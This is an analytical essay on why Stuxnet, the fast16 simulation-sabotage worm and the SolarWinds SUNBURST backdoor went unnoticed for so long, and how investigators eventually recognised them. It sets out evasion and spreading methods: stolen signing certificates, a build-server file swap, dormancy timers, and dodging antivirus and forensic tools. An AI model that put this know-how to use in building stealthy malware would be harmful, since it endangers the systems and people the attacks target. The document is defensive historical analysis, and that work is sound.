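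Ulasen changed his mind when he learned that many other computers on the customer's network had the same fault. Some of them had a fresh copy of Windows, which the customer had checked for unwanted programs. A software conflict could not explain that, so he concluded that malware was responsible. He does not say how long the computers had been crashing, so we can't tell from his account when anyone first noticed the problem.

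The investigation depended on a friendship between Ulasen and VirusBlokAda's partner in Iran, a security specialist. The partner tried to solve the problem himself, then went through technical support. When both failed, he contacted Ulasen directly, on a Saturday when Ulasen was at a wedding about 400 km from Minsk. Ulasen spent much of the party on the phone. On Monday they set up remote access to an infected computer and, after a great deal of work, found the malicious files.

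Ulasen and his colleagues then found that the worm could infect fully updated Windows computers through an unknown flaw. Windows uses digital signatures to decide whether to trust a driver, and the worm's drivers carried a genuine one from the chip maker Realtek. The team concluded that someone had stolen Realtek's signing certificate.

VirusBlokAda tried to warn Microsoft and Realtek privately and got no proper response. Ulasen then published details on the company's website and a security forum. The journalist Brian Krebs wrote about the case, and Andreas Marx, of the testing laboratory AV-Test, used his contacts to put Ulasen in touch with Microsoft's security team, which began work immediately. Ulasen later said that a company needs the personal email addresses of at least a couple of key people in such cases, and VirusBlokAda had none. The teams at MIT and Berkeley had also relied on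 personal contacts in 1988.

### Why the later versions were easier to find

Version 0.5 could infect only computers with Step 7, and it spread only when someone passed on an infected Step 7 project, for example by email or on a memory stick. It exploited no flaws in Windows. Langner writes that its installer looked like a legitimate, or at worst pirated, Siemens project, apart from a missing copyright notice.

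The attackers made each later version better at spreading. Version 1.001 could also copy itself across local networks and run automatically from memory sticks. The 2010 versions exploited a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files, which let them run from a memory stick even on an updated computer. Langner suspects the attackers had lost direct access to the people who carried files into Natanz, and so needed a worm that could reach it by itself. Symantec likewise thought self-copying may have been necessary to reach the right computers.

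By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60% of them in Iran. Most belonged to people with no connection to Natanz. Each additional infection made it more likely that the worm would malfunction on the computer of someone who would investigate. Version 0.5 had also crashed computers, but only once each and on purpose, to force a restart 20 days after installation, and few people would look into a single Windows crash.

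Stuxnet's stolen certificate and its use of an unknown Windows flaw also made its files stand out, so an analyst who found them would take them seriously. Kushner explains in *The Lessons of Stuxnet* that antivirus companies had come to rely on automatic tools that processed as many as 250,000 new malicious files a day. Symantec's products already flagged Stuxnet before July 2010, but under the catch-all name "Trojan Horse".

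Langner speculates that by 2009 the attackers no longer cared much about being discovered, and may even have seen some benefit in showing what they could do. The code is consistent with that, but also with attackers who accepted a higher risk of discovery because they had no other way to get in.

### Five months to identify the target

The first public accounts described a Windows worm. Frank Boldewin, a malware analyst, was the first to connect it to Siemens' monitoring software for industrial plants. On 19 July Siemens reported that it was investigating. The next day Symantec began monitoring traffic between infected computers and the command-and-control servers, which showed that the infections were concentrated in Iran. On 6 August Symantec reported that Stuxnet could place hidden code on industrial controllers, which suggested sabotage but did not yet identify a particular plant as the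 target.

Langner's team had meanwhile run a copy in its laboratory. An infected monitoring computer queried the controller every five seconds for data that did not belong there, and within hours the team realised that something was wrong. Langner says that his team identified the Iranian nuclear programme as the target, and that for months nobody wanted to believe it. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) first came out at a conference on 30 September. The summary of the February 2011 edition still suggests that the target might be a gas pipeline or a power plant, probably because nobody had revised that passage.

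The strongest evidence that Stuxnet targeted centrifuges came from the conditions the code checked before attacking. It looked for at least 33 frequency converters with the identification numbers of two manufacturers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Tehran. The frequency range it expected includes 1,050 hertz, which corresponds to the IR-1 centrifuge's normal speed. The press reports listed by CCDCOE include a Washington Post report of 15 November 2010 that new research had confirmed Iran's nuclear programme as the target, and a Reuters report of 29 November that Iran had admitted a cyber attack on its nuclear plants.

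The confirmation was reported 151 days after VirusBlokAda's first report. The teams at MIT and Berkeley analyzed the Morris worm in less than two days, but they had the source code of the system it attacked. Analysts needed to know about Windows, Siemens controllers and uranium enrichment to understand Stuxnet.

Langner published his discovery of the replayed sensor readings on the same day as the Washington Post's report. Langner (2011) complains that Symantec confirmed it three months later without crediting him. Iran's computer emergency team apparently did no testing in 2010. A former member told Langner that the team had followed his published findings.

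### Signs that people had seen earlier

Other people had found two of the flaws before the attackers used them. A variant of Zlob, an unrelated piece of malware, used the shortcut flaw in November 2008, but nobody identified the flaw until Stuxnet drew attention to it. In April 2009 the security magazine Hakin9 published details of a flaw in the Windows printing service, which all the 1.x versions of Stuxnet used to spread across local networks. Microsoft fixed it in September 2010, seventeen months after publication.

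These were missed chances to block Stuxnet, but they could not have revealed it. Fixing the printing flaw early would have removed one of several ways version 1.001 could spread. Fixing the shortcut flaw early might have kept the 2010 versions off many computers, perhaps including the ones Ulasen's customer saw crash.

The stolen certificates could also have raised an alarm. The attackers signed a driver with Realtek's certificate on 25 January 2010, and Verisign, which had issued the certificate, revoked it on 16 July, nearly six months later. The next day the security company ESET found another Stuxnet driver, signed with a certificate from JMicron, a company close to Realtek. Symantec thought someone might have physically entered both companies' premises to steal the certificates.

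An engineer in Iran came much closer to finding the worm. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from her book, that the worm infected Neda Industrial Group, an Iranian control-systems company, on 7 July 2009. On 22 July a Neda engineer who called himself Behrooz wrote on a Siemens user forum that every PC at his company was showing the same error message about a Step 7 file. He suspected a virus that spread by memory stick, because a clean computer developed the fault when he copied files to it from a stick but not when he used a CD or DVD.

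Behrooz's guess seems to have been right, since Stuxnet tampered with Step 7 files and spread on memory sticks. But virus scans found nothing, and nobody in the forum discussion appears to have solved the problem. If somebody had followed it up, the discovery lag of version 1.001 could have been about 30 days. Instead, another 330 days passed before VirusBlokAda's report. Behrooz and Ulasen had similar evidence, a fault on many computers that normal scans could not explain. Ulasen could analyse the infected files himself, while Behrooz apparently trusted the scan or had nobody to ask.

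The damage at Natanz was also visible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected the plant, had cameras outside the cascade rooms. After an inspection in January 2010, the agency reviewed the footage and was stunned by how many centrifuges workers were replacing, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *How Investigators Deciphered Stuxnet*. According to Zetter, the Iranian technicians apparently had no explanation either. The inspectors were there to track nuclear equipment and material, and the centrifuges were notoriously unreliable, so a high failure rate had many possible causes.

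It is still uncertain how many of those failures Stuxnet caused. Zetter reports that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by 328 between June and August 2009, and by 984 between June and November. Those drops equal exactly two and six cascades, so they show how much of the plant Iran had taken out of service, not how many centrifuges had broken. The usual figure for the damage is about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced in late 2009 and early 2010. The chairman of a US congressional hearing repeated that figure in July 2025, qualifying it with "reportedly" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Fully Operational*, 2026).

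Zetter writes that the changes at the plant matched what Stuxnet was designed to do. Langner is more cautious, because nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected and the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Zetter adds that Iran's daily output of enriched uranium had risen by 20% by June 2009 and held steady that summer. Stuxnet probably broke many centrifuges, but the evidence for this is that the timing matches, and the plant had thousands of spares to replace them.

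### The sample from 2007

The copy of version 0.5 that someone submitted in November 2007 was available to antivirus companies for about five years. Langner thinks recognising it in 2007 would have taken extreme forensic effort by someone already looking for an attack of this kind. No such attack was publicly known at the time.

Symantec found Stuxnet 0.5 around late 2012, when staff searched the company's malware database for files that resembled known malware, according to UPI (2013). Gaps in Stuxnet's version numbers had already suggested earlier versions existed. The search may have succeeded so late because the attackers had built version 0.5 partly on a different software platform, with code unlike that of its successors. Langner (2013) believes that without the cruder later version, nobody would ever have discovered the valve attack.

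The version 0.5 sample contained the complete valve attack, which showed that the attackers had started with the more complicated of Stuxnet's two attacks. Langner had assumed that they started with the simpler speed attack and were working towards the valve attack. The 1.x versions contained a disabled copy of the valve attack with a key piece missing, and Symantec had described it as unfinished. SecurityWeek's *Stuxnet Version 0.5 Targeted Crucial Valves that Feed Uranium Hexafluoride Gas* (2013) also reports that version 0.5 was set to stop spreading on 4 July 2009, 12 days after the attackers compiled its replacement.

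In 2013, Liam O Murchu of Symantec said there may be a still older version of Stuxnet, because the attackers were already registering domains in 2005 (Datamation, *Stuxnet malware older than most believed*).

### How Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz

According to a popular account, Stuxnet escaped from Natanz in the summer of 2010 because of a programming error. In this account, an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller, the worm copied itself to the laptop, and it spread worldwide when the engineer later went online.

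Langner argues that this cannot have happened. An infected controller held only the sabotage code and none of the code that infects Windows computers, so a laptop could not have caught the worm from it. Stuxnet also spread through memory sticks and shared local networks, not by looking for random targets on the internet. In his account, contractors who worked at Natanz carried it to their other clients, whose contractors carried it further. Some of these companies linked their offices through private connections over the internet, and the worm reached other countries that way.

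Symantec's evidence supports the part about contractors. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a list of the computers it had passed through. In September 2010 Symantec had too few copies to learn much from these lists, but *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* explains that it kept collecting them and that others shared theirs. From 3,280 copies, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The March 2010 version accounted for 69% of the infections, and the attackers had released it at only one of the five. Judging by the dates, this was Behpajooh, an engineering firm in Esfahan that Zetter names as a victim. So the attackers first released these versions outside the Natanz plant, and the worm could spread around the world without having to escape from it.

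That evidence is not conclusive. The 12,000 infections are a small part of the roughly 100,000 that Symantec counted. Langner's argument rules out a jump from a controller to a laptop, but an infected Windows computer or memory stick could still have left Natanz and started another chain of infections. The attackers probably expected some spread of this kind, because Stuxnet reported the names and addresses of infected computers to their servers.

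The attackers could not have removed the worm remotely, however. According to Langner, it had no command for removing its code from an infected controller, and the attackers lost contact with the copies in Iran in August 2010, when the national telecommunications company blocked their servers. The built-in stop dates only stopped the worm from spreading. In February 2013 Symantec reported that it had still detected a few inactive copies of version 0.5 in Step 7 projects around the world over the past year, more than two years after their stop date.

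## Fast16: built in 2005, explained in 2026

Fast16 was a Windows worm that falsified computer simulations of nuclear explosions. It stayed within one organisation's network, unlike Stuxnet, which was discovered because it spread widely and crashed computers. No victim of fast16 is publicly known. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at SentinelOne, found a copy in 2019 in a public malware collection. He and his colleagues needed another seven years to work out what it did.

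### Spreading across one network

The main program, svcmgmt.exe, looked like an ordinary Windows background service. It contained a driver, fast16.sys, that did the sabotage, and a small file that noted new network connections. Most of the main program's instructions were encrypted and written in Lua, a scripting language that programmers embed in larger programs so they can change what those programs do without rebuilding them.

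SentinelLABS and Symantec reconstructed how the worm spread.

1. It checked for a copy of itself already running and for the 18 security products that normally stopped it from installing. Most of these were firewalls, and its operators could override the check.
2. It installed itself as a service and set the driver to load when the computer next started.
3. It listed the other computers on the network and kept only those with local addresses.
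4. It copied itself to those machines, using the identity of the logged-on user, and started itself there. This worked best where administrators had left weak or default passwords.
5. It waited, then searched again.

All of these steps used standard Windows functions, so the copying would have looked much like an administrator's routine work. Fast16 also had no command-and-control server, according to the outline of *Cracking the Fast16 sabotage malware mystery* (2026), a Security Conversations podcast episode with Guerrero-Saade. Defenders therefore couldn't have caught it by noticing connections to a strange address.

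### Lowering the pressure

The driver waited for the Windows desktop to load, then watched every program file the computer read. It ignored files that weren't built with Intel's compiler. It compared the code in the rest with 101 rules and changed the matching instructions in memory, so the attackers did not have to alter the program on the disk.

Symantec confirmed that fast16 targeted two programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. Fast16 looked for simulations of an implosion bomb, in which high explosives squeeze a uranium core until a nuclear chain reaction starts. It left nearly all other simulations alone.

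The main attacks began only if the user had chosen one of three equations of state in LS-DYNA or one of three in AUTODYN. An equation of state is a formula for how a material's pressure changes with its density, and most of the six describe high explosives. Some quantity in the simulation also had to reach five times its starting value, and then the simulated density had to pass 30 grams per cubic centimetre (g/cm³). Uranium normally has a density of about 19 g/cm³ and reaches 30 only under the shock of an implosion.

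From that point, fast16 reduced the pressure results by a growing proportion as density increased. In LS-DYNA, the reported pressure fell from 100% of the true value at 30 g/cm³ to 1% at 60 g/cm³. The simulation did not have to reach 60 g/cm³, because the attackers used that figure only to set the rate of decline. For AUTODYN, they used several rates, depending on the version. The last column below is calculated from Symantec's figures, assuming a straight-line decline.

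| Program | Density at the end of the slope (g/cm³) | Share of true pressure there | Share at 33 g/cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 60 | 1% | 90% |
| AUTODYN | 60 | 42% | 94% |
| AUTODYN | 48 | 8% | 85% |
| AUTODYN | 47 | 10% | 84% |
| AUTODYN | 40 | 10% | 73% |

A third, cruder attack cut certain outputs to 10% of their true value as soon as an input was between 30 and 65, and kept them there.

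It is less clear what the engineers would have concluded. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by Kim Zetter in Zero Day, reports that two Symantec researchers, Vikram Thakur and Eric Chien, think the false figures made working designs look like failures, because the pressure seemed too low to start the chain reaction. But when Symantec ran a simulation up to 33 g/cm³, the tampering made the uranium look more compressed than it should have been, which could make a design look better than it was. Symantec's report leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just inconsistent numbers.

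### Why a second computer gave the same answer

An engineer who distrusts a result can repeat the calculation on another machine. If the results agree, a computer fault is unlikely to be the cause, because two machines rarely develop the same fault by chance. The worm defeated this check by installing the same driver on every computer it could reach, and each copy changed the same calculation in the same way. Guerrero-Saade said in *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, an episode of NPR's Planet Money, that the second computer would give "the right wrong answer". Repeating the calculation would have made the engineers more confident in a false result.

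Other checks could have exposed the tampering. A computer that had never been on the network would have given a different answer, and so would one running any of the 18 security products, because fast16 normally avoided those computers. An engineer could also have repeated the calculation in a simulation program that fast16 did not recognise.

A physical experiment would have been the best check on the results. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that Iran's nuclear weapons research probably continued after 2003 on a much smaller scale, using computer simulations and no physical tests. If Iran was the target, its engineers may have had nothing outside their computers to compare the results with.

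### A file that nobody could explain

| Date | Event | Time since the last build date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2005 | The attackers compile the main program | 0 |
| April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers leak a list that names fast16 | 11 years 7 months |
| October 2017, or some time in 2016 | Someone uploads the main program to VirusTotal | 11 to 12 years |
| 2019 | Guerrero-Saade finds it | about 14 years |
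| April 2026 | SentinelLABS publishes its analysis | almost 20 years 8 months |
| May 2026 | Symantec confirms the target | almost 20 years 9 months |

The leaked list was for National Security Agency (NSA) hackers who had broken into a computer and wanted to know whether another intruder was already there. It named suspicious drivers and included advice such as "pull back". The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on", and no other entry was like it. Guerrero-Saade told Planet Money that it felt like bait.

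Zero Day dates the upload to October 2017, but *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, gives 2016. Even if the later date is right, the file was available to researchers for eight and a half years before anyone published an explanation.

The two accounts of how Guerrero-Saade found it differ slightly. According to SentinelLABS, the researchers were looking for the earliest advanced spying program that contained a Lua engine, as Flame and several others do. Compiled Lua code always starts with the same four bytes, so they searched collections of malware from the mid-2000s for those bytes. They found svcmgmt.exe, which at first looked unremarkable but contained a file path, left over from when the program was built, that ended in "fast16.pdb". According to Planet Money, Guerrero-Saade started with the name from the leak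 and looked for a file that matched it.

Both clues mattered either way. The researchers could search for the Lua engine whether or not an antivirus program had flagged the file. The name in the leak gave them a reason to keep studying a file that almost every antivirus program classified as harmless.

By 2019, at least one person outside the operation had the file and good reason to think a state had made it. If that counts as discovery, Fast16 went undiscovered for about fourteen years and took another seven to understand, whereas Stuxnet took about five months to understand once it was discovered.

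One reason for the delay is that fast16's driver looks like a rootkit, a common kind of malware that hides deep in the operating system. Most analysts who examined it decided it was one and stopped investigating. The Security Conversations outline lists Costin Raiu and the research team at the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky among those who missed the sabotage routine. Guerrero-Saade suspected it did more, but after months of failed attempts he turned to other projects.

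### What AI contributed

Early in 2026 Guerrero-Saade wanted to know whether AI models could do his team's work, and fast16 made a good test because nobody had published a solution. He asked a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, to run the test. Kamluk decided he could not grade the models without knowing the answer, so he reverse-engineered the program himself. About two weeks later he told Guerrero-Saade that fast16 tampered with high-precision arithmetic. The models he had used to check his work gave the same answer.

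Zero Day describes this more briefly, as a decision to use AI after years of failure. The Planet Money account gives AI a smaller role and is probably more accurate, since both men describe the events in it.

Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a reprint of SentinelLABS's own account, reports that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tried to analyse the file alone and at best concluded that it was a rootkit, the same mistake that people had made. The models were much more useful as assistants. With Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a less experienced analyst could do in eight to ten hours what had taken Kamluk three weeks of full-time work. This comparison probably overstates somewhat how much the models helped, because by then the team knew what it was looking for.

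Models improved quickly after that. SentinelLABS turned the investigation into a test with eight stages, each introducing new evidence or a new task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished it in all three of its runs, and SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), an announcement for a September webinar, reports that two of six model families completed it.

GPT-5.6 Sol still made serious mistakes. In one run it found that some of fast16's rules also matched unrelated engineering programs, and suggested that fast16 might be a harmless compatibility tool. It then checked whether the matches would produce a meaningful set of changes. They did in LS-DYNA, but produced only scattered fragments in the other programs, so it dropped the idea. People still chose the goal, decided when to release evidence and reviewed the results. The shortage of experts has long limited how many old files anyone can examine this closely,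 but one expert can now supervise far more of this work.

### From arithmetic to a target

To find out which programs' calculations fast16 changed, Kamluk and Guerrero-Saade turned its rules into search patterns and ran them against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. SentinelLABS named three candidates: LS-DYNA; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling water.

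LS-DYNA stood out because Iranian researchers had used it to study explosives. Iran's nuclear agreement with world powers banned computer models of nuclear explosive devices, but the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) had already reported that Iranian researchers disregarded the ban in many studies.

A few days after the April report, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* independently analyzed the tampering routine. It worked out the shape of the false curve and found the numbers 60, 48 and 19 in the settings, but could not determine what they represented. Symantec's findings suggest that they are densities in g/cm³, with 60 and 48 as end points of the slopes and 19 as roughly the density of uranium before compression.

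That step needed people who understood both nuclear weapons and malware. In May, Guerrero-Saade and his podcast co-hosts discussed the theory that fast16 targeted implosion simulations and wondered who would be qualified to confirm it, according to Security Conversations' list of topics for a later episode. Symantec, with help from Albright's institute, confirmed in its report that LS-DYNA was a target and added AUTODYN. According to Zero Day, there may also be a third target that Symantec's researchers could not identify.

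### Whether the victims noticed

Nobody knows whether the people who ran the simulations ever found the worm, but some indirect evidence suggests they noticed bad results. Fast16's rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the simulation software. If the attackers added the groups in the order they appear, they targeted an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that users may have seen strange results, blamed the new software and gone back to the old version, which the attackers then had to target as well. That would count as first notice, even though the users had the wrong explanation. But Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal, and it depends on the assumption about the order.

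If that guess is right, the attackers also had a way of learning which version the engineers were using.

Albright thinks changes of 1 to 5% would not have looked unusual on a graph. On the LS-DYNA slope, the reduction passes 5% at a density of about 31.5 g/cm³, so a simulation that reached much higher densities could have looked wrong to an expert. The expert would then have needed to suspect the computer, and Thakur told Zero Day that people in 2005 still mostly trusted computers. Albright expects that the engineers doubted their designs, and perhaps each other.

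It is also uncertain whether anyone used fast16. Guerrero-Saade argues that someone did, because he could not have found it otherwise. However, Zetter suggests that the Shadow Brokers may have uploaded the file from their stolen collection, in which case the upload is not evidence of an attack. The leaked list is better evidence of use, because it was meant to cover drivers that NSA hackers might come across on other people's computers.

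### Who built it, and when

The list's advice to leave fast16 alone points to the United States or an ally as its maker. The NSA and the CIA told Planet Money that they had nothing to offer on the question, and the Israeli military did not reply. SentinelLABS also found version labels in the code like those Unix programmers used in the 1970s and 1980s, and took them as a sign of veteran engineers from government or military work. The labels are weak evidence, since many civilian programmers learned the same habits.

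Albright considers Iran the likely target but does not exclude North Korea or Syria. Guerrero-Saade is more confident that it was Iran, because the only known sabotage of this kind from those years was aimed at Iran's nuclear programme. But other sabotage could have remained unknown, as fast16 did until recently.

The report's headline claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet compares the year attackers built fast16 with the year researchers discovered Stuxnet. Zetter argues in Zero Day that the two date from the same period and were probably part of one campaign. Stuxnet's first known domain was registered about nine weeks after fast16's last build date. She writes that in early 2006 the Americans tested Stuxnet in the United States and showed President Bush the results, and that a Dutch mole installed it in Iran in autumn 2007. Symantec puts the gap at about two years, measured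 to when Stuxnet first became active.

Zetter is right that the five-year figure misleads. But even the two-year gap is measured from a build date, and nobody knows when fast16 first infected a computer. It could have been before 2005, and older copies may exist. The driver from July 2005 already had rules for up to ten software versions, which Symantec takes as a sign that the attackers had followed their target's updates over several years.

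Antiy makes the same objection to the five-year claim. It praises the technical work but calls the publication "psychological warfare", because the report came out in April 2026, while the United States and Israel were in conflict with Iran. Antiy also points to SentinelOne's government contracts and links with US agencies. Guerrero-Saade confirmed to Planet Money that he contacts US and Israeli intelligence before publishing such findings, and said that nobody objected this time. That doesn't show that either government asked for the report or chose its date. A simpler explanation for the timing is that Kamluk had solved the puzzle only earlier that year.

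Some of Antiy's technical claims have not held up. It warned that fast16 could cause bridges and dams to fail years later, through errors as small as the fifth or sixth significant digit. That warning was based on fast16 targeting the programs PKPM and MOHID, which later analysis ruled out. The errors that Symantec found are also thousands of times larger than the ones Antiy described.

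## SolarWinds: seen by several victims before one recognised it

At least three victims of the SolarWinds attack saw something wrong months before anyone understood the cause. The US Justice Department noticed strange traffic in late May 2020. Investigators at a think tank suspected its SolarWinds server in July, and the security company Palo Alto Networks blocked an attack on its own SolarWinds server in September. In December, investigators at Mandiant, then part of the security company FireEye, found the SolarWinds backdoor while trying to explain a break-in at their own firm.

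The backdoor, SUNBURST, was in Orion, SolarWinds' main product. The US government attributes the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, as CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) notes in an April 2021 update.

### A switch during the build

The intruders put a program called SUNSPOT on the build server, the machine that compiled Orion, and left SolarWinds' source code repository alone. *SUNSPOT*, a report by the security company CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds investigate, explains how the program worked.

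1. Every second, SUNSPOT looked for the Microsoft tool that runs a build. When it found the tool running, it read the tool's instructions from memory to see whether the product was Orion.
2. It checked that one of Orion's source files was exactly the version the intruders expected.
3. It saved a copy of that file and put a version containing SUNBURST in its place.
4. It waited for the build to finish, restored the original file and deleted the copy.

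The intruders worried most about a failed build, because SolarWinds' programmers would have looked for the reason. To guard against one, the intruders used the version check, switched off compiler warnings around their own code, and gave SUNSPOT a stop signal so that they would never have to kill it halfway through a swap.

SolarWinds then signed the altered Orion software as its own. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed a file since its publisher signed it, but the intruders had changed Orion before SolarWinds signed it. Stuxnet's makers had needed certificates stolen from two chip companies to make Windows trust their files.

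### What reached the customers

SolarWinds signed one of the infected files on 24 March 2020 and released it in an ordinary update. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes what happened after a customer installed the update.

1. SUNBURST did nothing until the file was at least 12 to 14 days old, with the exact wait chosen at random.
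2. It looked for antivirus and forensic tools. If it found certain ones, it stopped and tried again later, and it disabled some security services.
3. It looked up an internet address that included an encoded form of the victim's network name, which told the intruders whose network they had reached.
4. The reply to this lookup controlled what came next. It could shut SUNBURST down for good or direct it to a command-and-control server.
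5. SUNBURST then took orders from that server, in traffic that imitated the Orion Improvement Program, a genuine SolarWinds service. It kept what it learned in Orion's own configuration files.

Because of the wait, a customer who tested the update for a week would have seen nothing odd. The first effects came two weeks after the update, so an administrator who noticed them had less reason to suspect the update.

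The intruders had no interest in most recipients. Krebs on Security (2020) reported SolarWinds' first estimates: 33,000 customers used Orion, and fewer than 18,000 might have installed an infected version. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, from May 2021, explains that the 18,000 were downloads. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access. From a sample of lookup records, the company estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. SecurityWeek reported the US government's count as roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. By either count, the intruders used the backdoor against less than 1% of those who downloaded it. Most of the other servers that ran it produced only a few lookups.

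At the chosen victims, the intruders protected SUNBURST by keeping it separate from their next tool, Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing a network's defences that real intruders often misuse. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) describes the method. SUNBURST placed a script and a Cobalt Strike loader on the disk, then changed a Windows setting so that the script would run the next time Windows started a certain routine process. The script launched the loader and reversed the change. The computer's records then showed no connection between Cobalt Strike and Orion, so a defender who found Cobalt Strike could remove it and leave the backdoor in place.

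The intruders also gave nearly every copy of Cobalt Strike its own file name, folder and server address, so evidence from one victim was of little use to another. They turned off event logging before intensive work and turned it on again afterwards. Microsoft also found loaders with false compile timestamps, which were later than the dates the loaders had arrived on computers.

### From first access to disclosure

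The last column of this table counts to 11 December 2020, the approximate date on which Mandiant found the backdoor.

| Date | Event | Time until the backdoor was found |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Earliest known access to SolarWinds' network | about 23 months |
| 12 September 2019 | First known test of code in Orion | 456 days |
| 20 February 2020 | The intruders build SUNSPOT | 295 days |
| 24 March 2020 | SolarWinds signs an infected file | 262 days |
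| Late May 2020 | The Justice Department notices odd traffic | about 6½ months |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove their code from the build system | about 6 months |
| July 2020 | Volexity suspects the think tank's Orion server | about 5 months |
| 28 July 2020 | The backdoor reaches Mandiant's server | 136 days |
| September 2020 | Palo Alto Networks blocks an attack | about 3 months |
| 10 November 2020 | Mandiant receives the phone alert | 31 days |
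| 8 December 2020 | FireEye announces its own breach | 3 days |
| About 11 December 2020 | Mandiant finds the backdoor | 0 |
| 13 December 2020 | FireEye publishes its findings | – |

SolarWinds' update of May 2021 suggests that the intruders were already inside its network in January 2019, not just probing it. The company found that they had persistent access to its internal systems for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019. It did not know exactly when they first got in, so the intrusion may have begun before January. It also did not know exactly how they got in, but its three most likely explanations were an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords and a deceptive email.

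In the test run, the attackers added harmless code to Orion to see whether anyone at SolarWinds would notice, and nobody did. Accounts differ on when this happened. Cybersecurity Dive follows the company's first timeline and dates the earliest test to 12 September. SolarWinds later gave the date as October, and US regulators put the start in November. A trial that lasted several weeks would explain most of the difference.

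The intruders removed their code from the build system in June 2020. Microsoft suggests they had reached enough interesting targets by then and wanted to concentrate on them. But the updates they had already infected remained in circulation, and the backdoor reached Mandiant's server on 28 July.

### The Justice Department, late May 2020

Much of the evidence about SolarWinds' response comes from a lawsuit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, over what the company had told investors. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) quotes internal emails, instant messages and sworn testimony. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). The quoted messages are still good evidence of what employees knew, but the SEC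 was interpreting them as the accuser.

The SEC calls the first customer to complain "U.S. Government Agency A", but Brown referred to it as "DOJ" in his testimony. The Justice Department installed a trial copy of Orion in May 2020 and noticed that the software was contacting websites for no known purpose. Kim Zetter made this public in WIRED in April 2023, and Techzine's *‘Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020’* summarises her report.

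The intrusion was detected quickly. SUNBURST stayed dormant for at least 12 days after installation, so a copy installed in May would have been active for less than three weeks by the end of the month. Microsoft estimated that the intruders had only begun working by hand inside victims' networks that month.

According to Zetter, the department brought in Mandiant and Microsoft. The investigators suspected that someone had broken into the server directly, perhaps through a flaw in Orion, and in June the department asked SolarWinds to look into it.

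SolarWinds' staff came close to finding SUNBURST. They traced the odd connections to the part of Orion that contained it, called the BusinessLayer. They saw that the BusinessLayer was trying to send out information about the department's network, and that the traffic imitated SolarWinds' own. They also found signs that someone had been studying Orion since at least mid-2019.

On 18 June one employee wrote to a colleague that his biggest concern was an exploit that had been used elsewhere "but unnoticed". The colleague shared the worry. On 1 July Brown called the incident "very concerning" and set out two possibilities: either the attacker had already been inside the customer's network, or attackers were studying Orion for ways to use it in larger attacks. He did not list the possibility that SolarWinds itself had delivered the malicious code in a signed update.

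Zetter reports that contact between the investigators and SolarWinds ended in July with the question unanswered, and that the department bought Orion the following month. The department later said it learned of the hack on 24 December 2020. It could have noticed one strange server in May without knowing about an attack on thousands of customers, though Techzine's headline treats the two dates as contradictory. The May discovery was first notice, but nobody involved had yet recognised the supply-chain compromise.

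### The think tank, July 2020

The security company Volexity had already removed the same intruders from an American think tank twice. Its *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020) describes three incidents in late 2019 and 2020. In the first, Volexity found tools that had kept the intruders hidden in the network for several years. In the second, they returned through a flaw in the mail server and used a stolen key to get past its second login check. The intruders wanted the email of particular executives, policy experts and IT staff.

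The third break-in came through Orion. In July 2020 Volexity noticed suspicious administrative commands on the mail server and anomalies in the system that connects mobile devices to it. The intruders were exporting mailboxes, packing them into password-protected archives and downloading the archives through the webmail server. One archive there had the name of an ordinary image file.

Volexity traced the activity back to the Orion server. Between 30 June and 16 July, replies to that server's DNS lookups had directed it to a machine the intruders controlled. The intruders had also mistakenly left their own servers open to the internet. These servers answered web requests with an unusual arrangement of headers, and Volexity found nine addresses linked to nine domains by searching for that pattern. The intruders later corrected the mistake.

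By the end of July, Volexity had a list of the intruders' servers and believed that the infection had probably come from the Orion machine. The computers had restarted several times before Volexity arrived, which erased evidence held in memory, and Volexity could not tell whether the intruders had exploited an unknown flaw in Orion or got onto the machine some other way. It therefore concluded that it could not report the matter to SolarWinds.

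That was a careful decision, but in hindsight a harmful one. SolarWinds had an unexplained complaint from the Justice Department at the time, and a second report about the same product from an unconnected victim would have been strong evidence that the problem was not confined to one customer.

Some of the domains Volexity found were years old because the intruders had bought expired ones. Security tools often treat new domains as suspicious, and an old one avoids that check. A domain can therefore have been first registered long before the attack that uses it.

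### Palo Alto Networks, September 2020

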